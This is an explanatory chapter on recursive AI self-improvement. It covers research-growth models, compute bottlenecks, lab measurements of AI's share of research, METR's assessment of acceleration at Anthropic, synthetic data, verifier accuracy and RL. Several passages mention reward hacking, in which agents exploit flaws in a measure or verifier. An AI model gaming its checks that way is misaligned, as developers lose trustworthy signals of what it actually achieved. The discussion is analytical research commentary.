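People designed nearly all the algorithms behind today's AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines could take over this kind of work and called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises Good's idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build an even smarter one, until the latest version was far more intelligent than any person.

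Recursive improvement is a broader term for any loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. People can still do part of the work, and the loop need not be explosive. AI can write faster code and design better models and training methods. It can improve the training data by filtering out useless text or writing new problems for models to practise on. It can also find a better way for a group of agents to divide their work, which makes the group more capable without changing any model. This can help the same day, while a better training method helps only after a lab has trained a new model with it, which can take months.

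Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an early example. It keeps a collection of programs that perform some task. Gemini models suggest changes to the better programs, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions join the collection for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

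Gemini models helped to train Gemini in less time, but the saving was tiny. If every round of improvement saved 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. People also chose the problems and wrote the tests.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists often model research as a process that speeds up with effort and gets harder as it goes on. Let A be the level of AI software, for instance how efficiently it turns compute into ability. Then:

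growth rate of A = k · R^m · A^(−b)

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent m determines how much extra effort helps. If m is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52% faster, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b determines how quickly progress gets harder. If b is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases.

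While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that R rises in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate becomes k · A^(m−b), so progress accelerates only if m is greater than b.

With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years. The equation allows infinitely many doublings within fifteen years, though physical limits would end the process long before that. With b = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about twenty years.

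A fairly small change in b therefore turns an explosion into a slowdown. But even in the slow case, ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand without any new chips, so a loop could take AI a long way towards ASI without an explosion.

### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. AI can supply much more thinking without supplying any more chips. To allow for this, economists split research effort into thinking, L, and compute for experiments, C:

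R = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments better. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. The table shows how research effort changes when thinking increases a thousandfold and compute stays the same.

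| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266× |
| 1 (where R = √(L · C)) | 32× |
| 0.5 | 2× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thinking could at most double research effort. An elasticity of 1 is already enough to reverse the earlier result, in which each doubling took about 0.93 times as long as the last. With compute fixed, R then grows only with the square root of A, so an m of 0.6 has the effect of 0.3. Because that is less than a b of 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

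Better algorithms might ease the compute shortage by letting a lab run more experiments on the same chips. This helps if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones in use, the experiments grow as fast as the models do.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether more thinking can make up for scarce compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, thinking and compute were substitutes. When they adjusted for the growing size of leading models, the two were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. Four labs over ten years provide too little data to choose between these results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with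 scale, which favours the second result because small experiments would have understated that advantage.

A lab that trusts extrapolations like those of Khatri and colleagues can get around part of the problem by stopping unpromising RL runs early. Progress in other fields could help too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that speed one another up. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which then allow more software experiments. Linked loops like these can accelerate even when the software loop alone would die out. This would probably happen more slowly, though, because chip factories take years to build.

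### What the labs report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee it.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the first measurement of AI's role in Anthropic's internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more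 than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

By Amdahl's law, if the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from the work that people and Claude share. The index also relies on Claude to judge its own contribution.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

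Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) nevertheless argues that, under standard economic models, eight times as much code means coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, in a simple model where coding accounts for half of that output, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful when a machine can write extra lines so easily.

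OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by mid-August. The median researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on them, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Emberson tracks the growth of this spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents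 run, not what they discover. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks.

A November follow-up, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. If people still have to do the hardest engineering, that work could slow everything else down.

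Experiments could measure the speedup directly, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower in early 2025. It began a second trial that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second trial's results were unreliable, mainly because many more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become more useful, but it doesn't show how much faster they made the work.

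### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how busy its researchers were. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

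The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

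METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the estimate for all developers, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Whether AI caused the acceleration in AI progress is the hardest part to check. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace without AI doing the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the latest acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating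 AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable.

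METR has some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund it. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

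Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public August report, the company said the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

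Outsiders using only public data could easily have missed this acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone look compatible with a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased models show that the faster pace has continued. The acceleration so far has come from people working with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

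### How much faster researchers have to work

If AI doubles overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, reasons that overall progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. New algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows as before, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also run out sooner when researchers work faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

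Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speedup, which matches surprisingly well, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

Researchers disagree widely about how much faster staff would have to work to double AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic had suggested roughly 40, about ten times the speedup it was then observing.

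If the same relationship held, quadrupling the pace of progress would require researchers to work 25 times as fast on Redwood Research's estimate, 100 times on Cotra's and 1,600 times on Anthropic's. Research labour could therefore speed up greatly while the feedback loop remained weak. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each better model also speeds up the researchers who build the next one.

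### When ideas get harder to find

Sceptics can point to evidence that research has long needed ever more effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much progress researchers made in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the output of ideas per researcher had halved about every 13 years.

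These findings show that b is greater than zero, but a loop can still accelerate if research effort grows quickly enough. While research effort on chips rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If better chips had done the research, and effort had risen in proportion to their quality, progress would have sped up enormously. The ratio of progress to research effort is much less certain for AI software, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Past AI researchers also had rapidly growing compute for experiments, which a loop based on software alone would lack.

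In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop is far too weak to cause such an explosion. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. At its current strength, 100 units of improvement would lead to another 10 to 20, which would lead to another 1 to 4, and so on. The total would come to between 111 and 125 units, so the loop would add a useful 11 to 25 percent.

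Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, and that impressive figures for AI use translate into much smaller gains. Progress at the present rate already takes exponentially growing resources, so better AI might be needed just to maintain that rate. OpenAI's figures fit this argument. Its heaviest users increased their spending on agents about sevenfold over one summer, but nobody has reported a comparable increase in progress.

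Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR published its results from Anthropic's unreleased models. Those results weaken that part of his case. Many others also underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

However, one year of faster progress does not establish that m is greater than b. If b were larger and labs handed much of their research to AI over a single year, progress would speed up as research effort jumped, then slow again as ideas became harder to find. To rule this out, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising over several generations of models, without faster growth in compute. METR's findings therefore do not refute Naam's argument about diminishing returns, though the loop now looks stronger than it did in September.

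### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a strong loop, and superintelligence by 2030, mostly because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI does best on well-defined problems with checkable answers, where it can try many approaches and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. AI research has plenty of these problems. For example, a lab can check whether a new training recipe lowers a model's loss on unseen text, or reaches the same loss with less compute.

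Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want results mainly because they lead to deeper understanding, while labs mostly want methods that work, and recent progress in AI has needed little new theory. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks even the transformer could have arrived two years earlier, because people already knew about attention, the mechanism at its centre.

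The comparison is persuasive about the kind of thinking involved, but it leaves out the cost of checking. A computer can check a proof cheaply, so 10,000 agents can try 10,000 approaches. A lab has to train a model to check a training recipe. Patel and Han's pretraining study used small models and cost up to about $100,000 in computing time. If 10,000 agents each ran a study that size, the total could reach $1 billion, and the results might not hold for large models. AI research is therefore as checkable as mathematics only where small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

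Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the difficulty lies in defining a good measure. Agents that optimise a flawed measure will exploit its flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good general measures exist. One could test how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These tests are harder to cheat on than a familiar benchmark, but they measure only some of what an ASI would need and don't show, for example, whether a model can manage a supplier.

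Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, including video editing, but argues that narrow skill at AI research would be enough because better learning methods help everywhere. The transformer, invented for translation, also works for images, and reasoning models went from mathematics and simple programming to many other tasks. This is a good argument about methods, but what a model learns from one subject transfers less reliably to others, as Tan and colleagues' experiments with RL showed. A better method may therefore still need suitable training data in every field.

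Patel thinks AI researchers can produce that data as well. In the public datasets that Patel and Han compared, most of the improvement came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in medicine or law. But those datasets were for pretraining, and in many fields RL needs an expert to say what a good answer is.

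## Synthetic data: when a model can learn from its own output

Larger training runs need more text, and people don't write it fast enough. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the data. If human text runs out, developers must find another source or accept slower gains from pretraining. Synthetic data, which models or programs produce, is an obvious candidate because its supply grows with compute.

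### How much human text is left

The best-known forecast of when training text will run out is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). It uses the size of Google's index to estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, but a model can usefully train on the same text several times. *Will we run out of data*, Epoch AI's summary of the revised paper, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which fits the paper's median forecast of 2028.

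Epoch AI's newer and less optimistic *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, estimates that training sets are growing 2.7-fold a year and that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, but at that growth rate a tenfold increase would add only a little over two years. It is also uncertain how much a model gains from video compared with text.

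Models can easily produce text in the quantities required. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were generating roughly 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. That is about 36 trillion a year, or an eighth of the effective stock of human text. The important question is whether a model gains anything from training on model-generated text.

### Rephrasing, distillation and checked answers

The term synthetic data covers several methods, and they have very different prospects.

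In rephrasing, a model rewrites human text, for instance by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. This adds no facts, but it may help a model learn more from the facts it has. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures the gap that rephrasing could at best close. A small model trained repeatedly on only 5% of the text it needed, until it stopped improving, averaged 43.6% on nine tests. With as much fresh text as it could use, the same model averaged 48.4%.

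Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version solved more problems no matter how many attempts the two models had. Distillation is a good way to pass an ability on to other models, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

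The remaining method is to have a model attempt problems and then train it on the attempts that a verifier accepts. This is the only one of these methods that could plausibly improve the best existing model.

The evidence so far favours using synthetic data in the later stages of training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text. After pretraining, synthetic data works well for reasoning and RL, where answers can often be checked.

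### How a model improves on its first guess

A model can't learn to do anything new by training on a random sample of its own answers, because the adjustments from different answers cancel out exactly on average.

Selection changes this because a model can often use more compute to improve on its first guess, and because recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check 83 × 97 in seconds. So a search can find better answers, a verifier can pick them out, and training can make them the model's new first guesses, which gives the next search a better starting point. The extra information comes from the verifier and the computation used in the search.

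Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, described how this might work in programming. A model that correctly writes 500 lines of code once in a hundred attempts can train on its successes until it succeeds ten times in a hundred, then ninety. By then it will sometimes write 1,000 lines correctly, and the process can be repeated at that length.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest working example, and Genewein and colleagues use it as their model for language systems. Its neural network takes a chess position and immediately outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores hundreds of continuations, focusing on moves that the network rates highly or that turn out well. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that A loses a knight four moves later and ends up putting 70% of its effort into B. Training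 then adjusts the network to give B about 70% immediately. The rules determine who won the finished game, and training moves the network's estimates of the winner towards that result.

Search can greatly improve on a network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so in theory the program with search would win about 200,000 games for each one it lost to the network alone.

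AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook the strongest chess program in less than a day of training. This was possible because even a random game of chess ends in a result the network can learn from. AlphaZero also played against a copy of itself, which improved at the same pace, so the games were never much too easy or too hard.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applies the loop to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A network suggests a step based on what remains to be proved, Lean applies it and returns whatever is still unproved, and a search follows the most promising lines until nothing is left to prove. Training then makes the successful steps more likely, so the system needs less search for similar theorems and can prove harder ones.

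Mathematics has no opponent to supply problems of the right difficulty, so to train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, which gave tens of millions of formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean for it, and it took days, while contestants get nine hours.

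Language models run a looser version of the same loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RL became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because a program can check many answers in mathematics and coding. In a typical set-up, a model writes eight answers to a problem. The verifier gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used training method, then gives each answer a score:

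score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Right answers score +1.7 and wrong ones −0.6. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its score. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time.

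The search here consists only of repeated attempts and long reasoning, and every step in a right answer gets the same credit, even a mistaken step that didn't affect the result. A language model also can't start from nothing as AlphaZero did, because random text never solves a problem. It needs pretraining on human text before it can succeed even occasionally. After that, it needs relatively little human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the RL training of DeepSeek-R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them.

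### What happens without selection

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models degrade over successive generations when trained on unselected model output, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a model on encyclopedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

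When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one line out of every 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 lines that the current one has written. There is a 37% chance that none of those lines contains the fact, in which case the next model won't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations the text becomes more uniform, and errors build up because each model copies the mistakes of the one before.

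*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can set off a collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reached a more reassuring result in 2024 by keeping the original data and adding each new generation's data to it. In Shumailov's main experiments, the new data had mostly or entirely replaced the original. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching 100 times its starting value after 100 generations. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value (the limit of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on).

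Real developers are much closer to the second case, since they have no reason to delete the human text they already own. They do have to be careful with new web pages. The *AI Index Report* cites an estimate that AI has generated more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025. Keeping the old data limits the damage but doesn't make a model better.

Checking synthetic data before training on it helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than the unverified whole, and in some cases better than the full set of human-written data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses when this should happen, using linear regression, the standard test case for theories of model collapse. Whether filtering improves the next model depends on how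 much synthetic data there is, how strict the verifier is and how biased it is. Bias is the most worrying of these when the process is repeated many times. More data averages out a verifier's random errors but not its bias, so a verifier that slightly prefers long answers makes the answers longer every round.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

A verifier can be right 99% of the time and still accept almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and one in 100 is right. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers, but also one in 100 of the 9,900 wrong ones. That adds 99 wrong answers, so about half of the accepted data is wrong. If the verifier accepted only one in 1,000 wrong answers, about 10 would get through, and 9% of the accepted data would be wrong.

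In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that the verifier passes, then:

share of accepted data that is wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Share of attempts that are right | Verifier passes 1 in 100 wrong answers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
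| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The verifier's error rate therefore has to be well below the model's success rate. This is easy on problems the model can nearly solve already, but very hard on problems it rarely solves, where a new ability would be most valuable. A proof checker like Lean hardly ever passes a false proof, so the model can learn even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. At that success rate, a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers would accept about 10,000 of them for every correct one.

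A developer could run two verifiers and keep only the answers that both accept. If each accepts one in 100 wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 10,000. But the second verifier adds little if both are language models that accept the same bad arguments.

The formula also treats all wrong answers alike, but some kinds get past a verifier more easily than others. Training on the accepted data makes the model produce more of those kinds in the next batch, which is how a small flaw in the verifier grows into reward hacking.

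### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

Even with a perfect verifier, the loop may improve a model less than it seems to. In 2023 Patel's imaginary sceptic complained that nobody had shown RL raising a language model's underlying abilities. Two years later, Yue and colleagues produced the main evidence for that complaint, the pattern described earlier in which the original model catches up if it gets enough tries. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook the RL-trained ones on every benchmark. Given 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

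A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100% because it will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. RL then raises its success rate on one problem to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%.

The original models could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained models solved. They also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. If this holds generally, the loop can't improve a language model much. RL would run out of pretrained abilities to draw on, and pretraining depends on human text, which is running out.

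Critics first objected that the measure can reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also right, and on that measure RL helps at every value of k. But luck can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

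A better reply is that pass@k combines gains on some problems with losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others as it overtrained on problems it could already do. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the original model's level. The choice of problems may therefore matter a lot, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds its training around problems at the edge of what each model can do. The length of training may matter too. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, in which a model given prolonged RL reportedly solved problems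 that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal model features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and clearly active by the end. This is hard to reconcile with the view that RL only amplifies what is already in the model, though 13 features are few and their practical importance is unclear.

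*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports the idea that RL can build on its own gains by making small skills reliable enough to combine. If a task needs five skills and the model has each one 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If RL on easier tasks raises each skill to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. RL would then be able to improve models a lot, but only on problems that can be solved by combining existing skills in new ways. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites an experiment that found this limit. Models trained by RL could recombine skills they had learned, but remained weak at tasks that needed a genuinely different approach.

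The most recent study supports Yue and colleagues about ordinary training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that tests limit how much a model may write, so part of the gain from RL comes from finishing within the limit. It credits RL with new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Such cases were rare, even though this criterion can count problems the original model could sometimes solve. A model with a 5% chance of success will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

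On balance, RL can add abilities to language models, but the usual recipes mostly make existing ones reliable. This is not an inherent limit of the loop. AlphaZero's untrained network would also have played a brilliant game eventually, after an astronomical number of attempts, but that doesn't mean its training only brought out an existing ability. AlphaZero searched before every move, had a steady supply of opponents at its own level and repeated the loop a huge number of times. The models in Yue and colleagues' study had at most 32 billion parameters and got little of any of these. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, larger scale and many-step interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

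Results from 2026 also make the dispute less decisive for ASI. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing, among AI's recent results. The proof is written in Lean and was not in any model's training data. The next model can train on it, regardless of whether RL or test-time compute did more to produce it.

### Where the loop can pass human level

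The loop needs a verifier that takes little compute to run and makes far fewer mistakes than the model has successes, and a supply of problems slightly beyond the model's present level. Board games have both, and AI passed the best human players at chess and Go long ago. Formal mathematics also has both, so progress there has no obvious reason to stop at the level of the best mathematicians. Much of programming qualifies too, particularly when the goal is to make a program faster without changing what it does. The loop is less reliable for ordinary software, because tests only catch the mistakes their author thought of.

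These fields also matter for AI research, which consists partly of mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues expect everyday use to contribute too. Millions or billions of people ask models for help, and the models spend a lot of compute improving their answers, which could yield training data just beyond what a model can do unaided. But most of those answers come without a verifier, and a user who stops asking may be satisfied or may have given up.

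Search can only reveal what the rules and the available information already imply. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a computer can learn more about chess without observing the world. But a model can't learn from its own output alone whether a new drug damages the liver. It needs an experiment, or an environment that responds as the real one would. Fields such as law and business strategy have a different problem, because people can often still argue about whether an answer is good long after they have seen the result.

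Skills a model learns in fields where answers can be checked may carry over to other fields, but the RL experiments described earlier had mixed results, so developers can't count on it.

A deeper doubt is whether models can form new concepts this way. Genewein and colleagues describe co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that systems trained on human ideas may be able to recombine those ideas but not go beyond them. AlphaProof worked with definitions that people had written into Lean. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a new definition, but it doesn't measure whether the definition opens up a field, and none of the loops described here trains a model to look for definitions that do.

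## Simulation: learning in modelled worlds

A simulator is a program that responds to actions as some real or invented environment would. It can sometimes stand in for the real environment when a model needs to learn from the results of its actions. For example, a model can't learn from its own text how a robot's foot will slip on gravel. A dataset can't respond to actions, so recordings of a million flights don't show what would have happened if one of the pilots had pulled up two seconds later. In a flight simulator, an agent can pull up later, see the result, and go back to the same moment to try something else.

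Simulators differ in where their responses come from:

- Exact environments apply the real rules. A chess program contains all the rules of chess, and code that an agent runs on a computer really runs.
- Hand-written physics programs calculate motion from equations for forces, friction and collisions.
- Learned world models predict what will follow an action, based on recordings such as video.
- Simulated people and companies use language models or simple rules to play customers, colleagues or whole markets.

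Genewein and colleagues point out that wherever a good enough simulator exists, or AI can help write one, the supply of experience grows with compute. If 4,000 simulated robots each ran at ten times real speed, they would gather more than four years of experience every hour. For this to lead to ASI, skills learned in simulation must also work in reality, and simulators must cover enough of what an ASI has to do.

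### The reality gap

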